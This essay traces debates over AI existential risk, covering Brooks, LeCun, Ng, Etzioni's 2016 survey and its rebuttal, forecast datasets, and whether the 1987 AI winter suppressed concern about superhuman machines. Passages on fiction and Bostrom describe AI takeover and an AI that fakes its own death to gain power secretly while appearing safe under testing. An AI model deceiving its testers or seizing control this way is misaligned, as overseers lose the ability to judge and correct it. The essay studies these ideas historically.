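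The first report of Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, in 2016, was more reassuring. The panel found no reason to think AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". It said that no machine had long-term goals that it could sustain by itself, and that none was likely to have them in the near future. These findings cover only the near future, while Bostrom and others were mostly asking about what would happen later.

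### Brooks, LeCun and Ng

Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They were responding partly to advances in *deep learning*, which trains neural networks with many layers. In an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in the field, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the people developing the technology thought the most alarming statements sounded overblown.

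In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". A program could label pictures of cats without knowing that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. The Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner made by his previous company, iRobot, slows near obstacles and circles wherever it detects dirt, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. Brooks argued that a machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people before it could outwit them.

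Brooks also pointed to Lenat's Cyc project, which began during the boom and had collected millions of logical sentences about the world without giving any program even a simple understanding of it. He thought faster computers alone would not help. He noted that winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and that they succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling.

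Brooks was right that a machine would have to understand a great deal about people to overpower them, but it would not need to be malevolent. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could destroy an irreplaceable document without any information that the document had an owner. A softbot can do little damage because its abilities are limited, but the dispute was about far more capable machines.

A year later, Brooks (2015) argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that people who see a machine do one task well assume it has the wider competence of a person who could do that task. A program of the time might correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. But it might give the same label to a collage of baby parts, and it could not tell a robot where to hold a bottle. He concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded".

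The same essay contains some evidence against such confidence. Brooks wrote that the new programs labelled images much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. He also recalled that many researchers had wrongly been sure back-propagation had no future. He said nobody knew how long the next steps would take, and if that is right, nobody could rely on their taking centuries.

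Yann LeCun, who had just become head of Facebook's AI laboratory, was also worried about hype. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he answered a question about the singularity by comparing research to driving in thick fog. He said a new method feels like an open motorway but is really a car park with a brick wall at the far end. Every wave of AI, including rule-based systems, had in his view brought "irrational hype" and then a backlash. He thought deep learning might go the same way, although each wave had left useful tools behind.

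LeCun did expect machines to rival human intelligence eventually. He doubted the singularity because growth that looks exponential may turn out to be the start of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Suppose a machine's ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Compare this with an S-curve that starts out almost the same but has a ceiling of 1,000:

$$E(t) = 2^t \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(t) = \frac{1000 \cdot 2^t}{999 + 2^t}.$$

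After five years the two curves reach 32 and 31, and nobody measuring real programs could tell them apart. After 15 years they reach 32,768 and 970. So LeCun was right that a few years of rapid progress cannot rule out a ceiling. This is a good objection to Solomonoff's equations, which leave out anything that slows progress.

LeCun's argument that progress follows an S-curve is a weaker objection to the warnings. If human ability is 100 on this scale, the exponential curve passes it after 6.6 years and the S-curve after 6.8. The S-curve's ceiling makes people safer only if it is not far above human ability, and LeCun did not claim this.

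Other researchers worried mainly about what hype would do to AI itself. In June 2017 the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan told a panel in San Francisco that there was "way too much hype" (Vanian, 2017, *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence*). According to MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus gave the most explicit warning about another winter, saying that overselling deep learning risked "seriously dashed expectations". By Haigh's account, investment had instead grown far beyond its 1980s level by 2025. The boom does not prove Marcus wrong, because he described a risk without giving a date, but it suggests that hype isn't a reliable sign that a winter is close.

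Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, argued that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might face either problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but dangerous AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". Ng had been on a committee on the subject at Asilomar in 2009. In March 2016 he told an audience that he did not object to such committees but did not want to be on one, according to Fortune (2016).

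A year later, Ng added that talk of evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). His concern was reasonable because attention is limited, though people can study both problems.

Ng's comparison with Mars works only if the danger is visible long before it becomes serious. A settlement on Mars would fill up over decades, and the settlers could track their numbers as it did. In Good's intelligence explosion, people might not have time to notice the danger and respond. Ng had a stronger argument when he questioned whether early research would help. Gordon had shown that people could study the safety of learning agents using very simple programs, but nobody knew whether her methods would work on machines far more capable than their designers.

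### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

In September 2016 Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a survey to show that experts did not share the alarm. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes its design. The AAAI had sent an anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, an honour it gives for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them replied, or 41%:

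| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was either impossible or too far off to foresee. But most of the fellows chose the third answer, which covers everything from 26 years to many centuries, and 75% expected superintelligence to arrive at some point.

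Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of the main AI textbook, made that point in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They also objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who answered him saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance, or extremely bad, for humanity. Most of the people approached for each survey did not respond, so neither survey measures opinion precisely.

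Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted him as not worried, although he was. Russell mainly disagreed with Etzioni about what follows from a late date. He and Dafoe pointed out that Bostrom had explicitly said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. They asked whether people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts thought those were more than 25 years away.

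Dafoe and Russell went too far when they said that, to their knowledge, none of the well-known people who had pointed to the risks had ever claimed that superintelligent AI was imminent. Their list included Good, who guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. That date was well within the foreseeable future by Etzioni's standard, and the guess was wrong. A sceptic could fairly have used it against him, but Good's argument that people might lose control of a superintelligent machine does not depend on when the machine arrives.

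The reply also included a warning about expert denials. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A leading expert can therefore be badly wrong about what is possible in his own field, but one case can't show how often that happens. Someone on Etzioni's side could list plenty of inventions experts expected that never came.

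Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought scientists should base statements about risk on data, and added that "time will tell".

Etzioni still thought AI could do harm. A year later he proposed three rules, listed in Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017). An AI system should obey the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and keep or share confidential information only with permission. In 1994 he and Weld had tried to build such limits into a program's planning, whereas he now wanted regulation, though still for systems that people could control.

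### Testing the inference from past hype

Muehlhauser studied old forecasts partly in response to a view he had come across, that people had repeatedly overhyped AI and so current projections were probably too optimistic as well. Applied to risk, the argument is that people should discount the new warnings because these also assume very capable machines, which researchers had promised before and failed to build.

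The boom of the 1980s is poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because its promises mostly concerned narrow tools. A company that bought an expert system and could not afford to maintain it learned something about hand-written rules but very little about how far away human-level AI was, since hardly anyone had promised that. The forecasts made between 1956 and 1973 are much better evidence, because Simon, Minsky and others were predicting general abilities, and the dates they gave or implied passed without machines that had them.

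Brooks relied on a larger set of forecasts, 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Researchers had analysed them and found that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and that the predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".

Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection may therefore provide less evidence than 65 independent forecasts would. The futurists read each other's work and corresponded, and several used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. If his estimate was wrong, many of their forecasts would be wrong for the same reason. The people who collected the forecasts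 also had ties to the futurists, and might have found different forecasts if they had known more machine-learning researchers.

Failed forecasts are a reason to give early dates less weight. Suppose someone puts the chance of superhuman machines within 30 years at 40%, then lowers it to 10% after reading the history. If such machines would have a 15% chance of being disastrous, the risk of disaster within 30 years falls from 6% to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks the 15% is too high will get a smaller answer. But failed predictions about when the machines would arrive are not evidence about that 15%. To argue for a lower figure, a sceptic has to answer Good, Vinge or Bostrom on whether people could keep control.

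The sceptics' better argument is that experts are very bad at judging how far away human-level AI is. This is well supported, and it undermines any claim that superhuman machines will arrive in a particular decade. But it also undermines the sceptics' own dates. Etzioni's evidence was a survey of experts on when superintelligence would arrive. Brooks called the timescale "a completely open question" in the same essay in which he said that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries. If the question is open, it is sensible to spread one's estimate over a wide range of dates, including some early ones.

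A critic can also challenge a method directly instead of relying on the field's record, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did in a 1965 report on the AI programs of the time. Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus had been largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant that it could not do it with the programming techniques of the 1960s. Readers could learn much more from his arguments than from a list of failed predictions, but the arguments applied only as long as researchers kept using those techniques.

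### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research. Senator, whose paper compares the expert-systems boom with the current one, notes that 25 experienced researchers prepared the report and 475 people answered its survey. Its authors included Brooks, Etzioni and Russell, as well as Horvitz, Selman and four other members of the Asilomar panel. Some of them had disagreed in public a decade earlier but could evidently still work together on the field's direction. One of the report's 17 topics was how perceptions of AI compare with reality, and Brooks and Marcus took part in a video discussion of it (Smith 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*).

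Haigh's 2025 column criticises the warnings more sharply than most. In 2023, hundreds of machine-learning experts, many of them senior managers, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Haigh calls this "critihype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that makes a technology seem more important than it is. He also thinks such warnings get much of their persuasiveness from the name "artificial intelligence". If someone warned that large language models would kill everyone, people would ask how, but they have all seen films in which an artificial intelligence tries to kill everyone.

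The incentive he describes is real. Feigenbaum stood to gain from his warnings about Japan in the 1980s, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises the product's power. But Good and Wiener had no AI company to promote when they gave their warnings, and Horvitz feared in 2014 that such anxiety would hold back research. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not show that the claim is false.

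Haigh ran his own test, on a different question, using a well-known puzzle. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the last door raises the chance of winning a car from one third to two thirds. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then wrote six variants, changing a few words so that switching would not help, and ChatGPT gave the wrong advice in all of them. In one, the host's door revealed the car, and ChatGPT still advised switching to the remaining door. He concluded that the program was faking its reasoning, an updated version of McCarthy's complaint about brittleness. His results describe the ChatGPT of about 2024 and are poor evidence about systems released since.

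Haigh also writes in Communications of the ACM that he worries about the energy AI consumes, the power of large technology companies, and the handful of very rich men who make decisions for everyone else, but that he does not expect a superintelligent machine to murder him.

LeCun still makes the argument he made in 2014. He told TIME, in the article *Yann LeCun*, that the main difference in the latest hype cycle was that people had something to play with. In January 2026, The New York Times' *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end* reported him saying that many past AI projects had seemed like a way forward and then "ran out of steam". He expected the same of large language models. Subbarao Kambhampati, another veteran researcher, agreed that these models were not a path to true intelligence, but he pointed out that they were increasingly useful for lucrative work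 such as programming and that LeCun's alternative methods were unproven.

In May LeCun told Axios that nothing about AI was "qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). But in a talk at Brown University a month earlier, he had said that almost none of the new *agentic* systems, which take actions in the world, can predict the results of what they do, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). He probably overstated how little they can predict, since a programming agent would be of little use if it could not predict what its changes would do. But his worry is close to that of Ornstein, Smith and Suchman in 1984, who objected to giving a machine more authority than its abilities justified. Someone can therefore expect the current methods to fail and still think that people are using them dangerously.

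Senator, who knows the history of expert systems as well as anyone in the dispute, writes that its most obvious lesson is that AI researchers should be careful about their claims. He does not conclude from it that the warnings about AI risk are empty. He has good reason to think researchers are excited again. The main AAAI conference had one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024. Senator also cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing.

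He sees one important difference from the 1980s. Manufacturers produced Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories. Some of the world's richest corporations now make specialized hardware and build it into ordinary computing systems, so a collapse like that of 1987 would need a different cause.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and a winter follows, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He thinks and hopes realism is the most likely. But he does not rule out that larger models will lead to AGI, and he describes the danger in that case as a "super-human intelligence that becomes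 a threat to humanity".

Senator also describes a way a winter could start that nobody on the 1984 panel had mentioned. Companies racing each other might release AI systems without understanding the risks, and cause a disaster that costs many lives or a great deal of money. He expects governments would respond with heavy and overly broad regulation, and funding for both research and applications would largely disappear. If he is right, researchers who fear another winter have reason to worry about accidents as well as hype.

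## Did the winter cause the neglect of superhuman risk?

AI researchers had written very little during the boom about the danger that machines might take control from people, so the winter had almost no discussion to suppress. It may still have delayed a revival of interest, though that is much harder to test. After 1987 researchers had good reason to avoid sounding grandiose, and a warning about such machines can sound like a promise that somebody can build them.

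### What each explanation predicts

The claim is that noticeably more AI researchers would have written in the 1990s about losing control of superhuman machines if the expert-systems market and the government programmes had not collapsed. It is about what researchers wrote because nobody seems to have surveyed their beliefs about human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. If the claim is right, concern should have been fairly common in the field before 1987, fallen afterwards, and risen again when funding returned.

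There are at least four other explanations, and several could be true at once. Researchers may have given up on human-level AI in the 1970s and not gone back to it. They may have seen that no program was anywhere near human ability and reasonably put off thinking about the danger. They may have been busy with other dangers, such as nuclear war, unemployment and faulty software. Or they may have considered the subject science fiction and left it to novelists and futurists.

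| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The winter | Concern is common before 1987, falls afterwards and returns with the money | It was rare during the boom, did not clearly fall, and began to grow before the money returned |
| The retreat of the 1970s | Forecasts of human-level AI dry up well before 1987, and the boom does not revive them | Muehlhauser's collection has three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 |
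| No program near human level | Concern depends on what programs can do, whatever the funding | There was little in the 1980s and much more after deep learning, but Good and the futurists did not wait |
| Other dangers | Researchers write and organize about other harms in the same years | They did, but they might not have written about superhuman machines otherwise |
| Science fiction | Researchers keep their distance before and after 1987, and outsiders do most of the writing | This mostly fits, with exceptions such as Minsky and Moravec |

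### The collection of forecasts

The best evidence on timing is the collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser used. MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather it. The original version had 95 entries, the number Brooks cited. Armstrong and Sotala, who analysed the collection in 2012, called AI predictions "as confident as they are diverse".

According to the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts staff cut the collection to 65 predictions. They removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, statements that were not really about general AI, and some entries gathered in a biased way. They also dropped predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, and added a few that the original search had missed.

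Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into four groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971. Another 18 came from futurists who got to know each other in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remaining group, "other", but that would bring the total to 75. He also writes that the first three groups make up about 70% of the collection. Their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so 29 is almost certainly a mistake for 19.

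Only three of the forecasts date from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. AI Impacts counts six forecasts from before 1980, and five of those must be by the earliest AI scientists, so one of Moravec's presumably dates from the 1970s. Muehlhauser's source for Waltz is from 1988, and Moravec's other forecast is probably the one in *Mind Children*, published the same year. If so, the collection contains no forecasts from the boom and two from the year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

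In the 1990s, by contrast, the rate at which forecasts were published rose about tenfold in the middle of the winter, and most of the increase came from outside AI. AI Impacts classifies 18 forecasts from before 2000 by the forecaster's occupation. Seven came from AI researchers, mostly very early ones, eight from futurists and three from other people. Eight of the 18 were made before 1993, which leaves about ten for the seven years from 1993 to 1999, compared with three for the previous 22 years.

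The predicted dates also suggest roughly when forecasters became more cautious. All six forecasts from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which is the median for the whole collection. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. Later forecasters were less optimistic, but their waiting times were fairly similar before and after 2000. So the change seems to have happened between the early forecasts and the 1990s. The collection has too few forecasts from that period to date the change more precisely, but it shows no sign of a break at 1987.

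### How far to trust it

Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, co-founded the institute that commissioned the search. LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews, came from the same institute. The collection lacks several qualifying forecasts that Muehlhauser came across, as well as Solomonoff's from 1985. A mailing list is also much easier to search than the printed proceedings of a 1982 conference.

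These biases could explain part of the rise in the 1990s. They could explain all of it only if the searchers missed about nine in ten of the forecasts from 1971 to 1992 and found every one from 1993 to 1999. That seems unlikely, but it would not be surprising if they missed half or two thirds of the earlier ones.

Published forecasts also tend to come from people with something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people, and in about half the comparisons the surveys gave later dates, typically by about a decade. This bias would be a serious problem in using the collection to estimate what researchers believed in 1985, but it matters less here because the claim about the winter concerns what people were willing to publish. If even the people most eager to predict human-level AI published very little about it during the boom, the subject can't have been popular.

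The larger limitation is that forecasting advanced machines is different from warning about them. Moravec forecast superhuman machines and welcomed them, while Wiener warned about machines that pursue the wrong purpose but gave no date for their arrival. The collection is useful mainly because people who never discuss whether human-level AI might arrive seldom discuss losing control of it.

The set of forecasts is a poor guide to what happened after 2000, because more than a third of them are replies to questions Kruel sent people. Those people included a Fields medallist, a neurobiologist and a historian, and some of them might never have published a forecast otherwise. A rise in forecasts in 2011 and 2012 therefore reflects Kruel's questions more than funding.

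### The boom as a test

AI had plenty of money from 1980 to 1987, so those years are a good test of the claim that the winter caused the neglect. If researchers had kept quiet about superhuman machines mainly because of poor funding, they should have discussed them more during this period.

Researchers rarely discussed superhuman risk before the winter. Muehlhauser and Salamon list only three discussions of an intelligence explosion from those years. Titles in AI Magazine, published by the main American AI society, give a similar impression. Of 107 titles from most of its issues between summer 1983 and winter 1986, three plainly concern law, employment or ethics: Willick's on legal questions, Nilsson's on employment and income, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's on the ethics of reloading a human memory. None mentions superhuman machines or loss of control.

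A count of titles misses topics that appear in an article but not in its title. The transcript of the 1984 panel, for example, is in the sample as "The dark ages of AI", and a reader couldn't tell from that title that Waldrop spent his time on the public's fears. The count also covers only the boom, so it can't show whether anything changed after 1987. But if many researchers had been worried about superhuman machines in 1985, at least one or two would probably have said so in a title.

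Concern probably did not fall after the crash, either. During the boom, Minsky and Solomonoff were the AI researchers who discussed superhuman machines in print, and Good wrote about them from outside the field. In the eight years after the crash, Moravec published *Mind Children*, Minsky wrote about robots as our children, and Russell and Norvig asked in their textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. These numbers are too small to show an increase, but they make it hard to argue that a thriving discussion had ended.

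The return of concern fits the claim better, since investment and warnings both grew greatly in the 2010s. Fast and Horvitz note that the steep rise in newspaper coverage from late 2009 followed both a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. Money, attention and more capable programs all arrived within a few years, so this period alone isn't enough to tell which of them made people worry.

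The AI boom of the 1980s brought money and attention but produced only narrow programs, and concern about superhuman machines stayed rare. Concern spread during the later boom, which brought both money and programs that kept getting better at many different tasks. Two booms are a small sample, but they suggest that concern depended more on what researchers could build than on how much funding they had.

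Some of the renewed concern also came before the money arrived. Russell and Norvig gave the subject more space in the 2003 edition of their textbook than in the 1995 edition, and more again in 2009, while AI was still in what Haigh calls a two-decade slump. A single textbook can reflect its two authors' interests, but this one was the standard introduction to the field.

### Why the retreat of the 1970s lasted

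The retreat after about 1973 explains the timing of the neglect better than the winter does, and it happened while the field was growing. Muehlhauser quotes Nilsson calling the decade from about 1975 to 1985 the "boomtimes" of AI.

Researchers seem to have become cautious because their own work disappointed them. Danny Hillis, who later founded Thinking Machines Corporation, remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations. This is one person's memory, told to a historian long afterwards, but the disappointment he described did not require a cut to the laboratory's budget.

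Daniel Crevier published his history of AI in 1993, in the middle of the winter, so he was well placed to notice if the crash of 1987 had just taught researchers not to make grand forecasts. He attributed that lesson to the failed forecasts of the 1960s instead, and wrote that some of the older researchers had cautioned their younger colleagues when funding returned in the early 1980s. They did so at the 1984 panel in Austin, for example.

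The caution persisted because existing programs were still far from human ability. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave this reason as early as 1963, when many of his colleagues were very optimistic. He considered what people would do if machines became smarter than humans and began to take over. Judging by the machines of the time and by how hard it was to program anything general, he thought this was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.

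Shannon was right that superhuman machines were far off, and most AI researchers of the 1980s could have said the same. That was a good reason for most of them to work on something else, but it doesn't explain why so few worked on the danger. SIGART had 3,500 members in 1978, so if 1% had spent time on it, 35 people would have.

In a 1970 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good wrote that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for that purpose. The timeline has only two entries for the rest of the decade, a novel and a 1974 essay by Julius Lukasiewicz, who doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict the effects of such a machine.

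### War, jobs and faulty software

Computer scientists formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) over the danger of nuclear war, not superhuman machines. Its campaign against DARPA's plans counts against the view that computer scientists were afraid to sound alarmist.

Fear of unemployment was older. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), an essay on the first four decades of American AI, mentions a US Department of Labor bibliography of more than 800 publications on the effects of automation from 1956 to 1963. President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject in 1964. According to Garvey, the fear faded in the late 1960s, when it became clear that AI's pioneers could not keep their promises.

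This supports part of the reasoning behind the claim about the winter, that people worry less about a technology after it disappoints them. But the disappointment Garvey describes came about twenty years before the market for expert systems collapsed, and it concerned the general abilities that the pioneers had promised. The failure of a program for configuring computers or approving loans would have been a much weaker reason to stop worrying about superhuman machines.

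The New York Times of the early 1980s also covered more immediate harms. Fast and Horvitz collected summaries of its articles from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977. The first article they found expressing worry that AI would put people out of work dates from the early 1980s, as does the first report they found of a robot killing someone, a factory worker struck by its arm.

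It is less clear that these dangers crowded out concern about superhuman machines. If they did, some of the people who wrote about missiles or radiation machines would otherwise have written about an intelligence explosion. CPSR's members seem unlikely to have done so, because they argued that computers were too unreliable to be trusted with weapons, and a warning that computers might soon outthink everyone would have fitted badly with that campaign. Leveson was interested in software that was already injuring people. Weld and Etzioni are more likely candidates, since they began with Asimov's robots, but they chose a problem they could solve with the planners of 1994.

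### Science fiction

Much of the early thinking about superhuman machines appeared in novels. Four of the 13 entries in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which runs from 1863 to 1993, rest wholly or partly on fiction. In 1966, a novel and a work of non-fiction made nearly the same argument. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* describes a race between the United States and the Soviet Union to build superintelligent computers, one of which takes over the planet. In the non-fiction work, a writer named Cade reasoned that a country with such a machine would get bad advice if it restricted the machine's information, and would in effect hand the government over to the machine if it did not. Other countries would then have to do the same or be dominated.

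Readers could follow Cade's argument without a story and dispute it step by step. Some other ideas appeared only in fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program that spreads through computer networks learns to fake its own death so that it can grow more powerful in secret. Bostrom later made this kind of deception part of his case that testing a machine while it is weak may not reveal how it will behave once it is strong, but in 1980 a researcher could read about the problem only in a novel.

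AI researchers had their own reasons to stay away from such stories. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who chaired the Austin panel eight years later, wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". The press had also embarrassed the field over superhuman machines specifically, 17 years before the winter. In 1970 Life magazine printed an article on the Stanford robot Shakey that attributed a forecast of human-level AI to Minsky. He denied making the forecast and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said the researchers had been "completely taken in" by his apparent sincerity.

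Garvey (2019), in *Averting a.i. catastrophe*, writes that AI scientists long dismissed the public's concerns as the irrational fears of ignorant people misled by the media. This claim is too sweeping for some periods, since about half of those who answered the question in 1972 did not call the risk of a takeover negligible. But it does fit the 2009 advice of the Asilomar panel's subgroup to explain to the public why scientists felt comfortable.

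The winter may have strengthened the link between AI and science fiction. Fast and Horvitz found that the New York Times associated the two most strongly in the early 1990s, when it published few articles about AI. Perhaps journalists who had no new products to report on wrote about films and novels instead. By then, much of the serious discussion of superhuman risk had moved to the Extropians' mailing list. An AI researcher who took up the subject in 1995 would have been associated with novelists and transhumanists, which was unlikely to help them get funding.

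### Whether it cost researchers their careers

The most direct evidence that the winter caused the neglect would be an AI researcher of the 1990s saying that he or she had wanted to write about dangerous machines but held back to protect a career. Most of the testimony about reputation, including Swaine's in 1994 and Markoff's and Senator's much later, describes people avoiding the name "artificial intelligence". Choosing whether to use that name was separate from choosing whether to write about superhuman machines.

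Moravec comes closest to giving first-hand evidence that the winter caused the neglect. In 1998 he complained that only "irrelevant goofballs" expected anything important from AI soon, but he was explaining why nobody would pay for a supercomputer. He had been publishing his views for twenty years and still had his post at Carnegie Mellon, although he was senior enough to take risks that a graduate student could not. Minsky was even more secure. The people inside AI who wrote about superhuman machines in the 1990s were mostly well established, as one would expect if the subject was bad for a career. But this was also true in the 1960s and 1980s, so it does not show that the winter made things worse.

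Researchers also remembered reacting to an earlier shortage of money in the opposite way. Patrick Winston told Fortune in 1982 that when AI was hard to fund, he and his colleagues had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Moravec, interviewed for Crevier's book, gave the same account of the early 1970s. Researchers had promised ARPA too much, did not dare to promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more, until the agency cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Both men were looking back, Moravec from about twenty years later. If they were right, a lack of money does not automatically make researchers modest. They may have reacted differently after 1987 because they had already lost funding this way once, but then the earlier cuts would explain a good part of their later modesty.

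People who keep quiet to protect their careers rarely publish the reason, so the lack of published accounts is weak evidence that nobody did this. Referees' reports, rejected grant proposals and private letters from about 1988 to 1998 would be more informative than anything printed at the time. So few researchers were writing about superhuman risk that the conclusion would change if a few dozen had abandoned the subject for this reason.

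### Whether the winter delayed a revival

A weaker claim is that researchers would have returned to the subject sooner if the boom had lasted. This is plausible for researchers early in their careers. During the winter there were fewer grants and jobs, and they went to people doing narrow, measurable work. With more money, somebody might have paid a few young researchers to follow up Solomonoff's equations or Minsky's warning.

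But the boom had not encouraged that sort of work either, and both Solomonoff and Schank had complained that it drew students into building expert systems. Another ten years of rising sales might have kept the field's best people writing expert-system rules for insurance companies. After the crash, methods that learn from data had less competition for researchers' attention, and those methods eventually led to the programs that made many more people worry. If the winter sped up that progress at all, it may have caused the worry to arise sooner.
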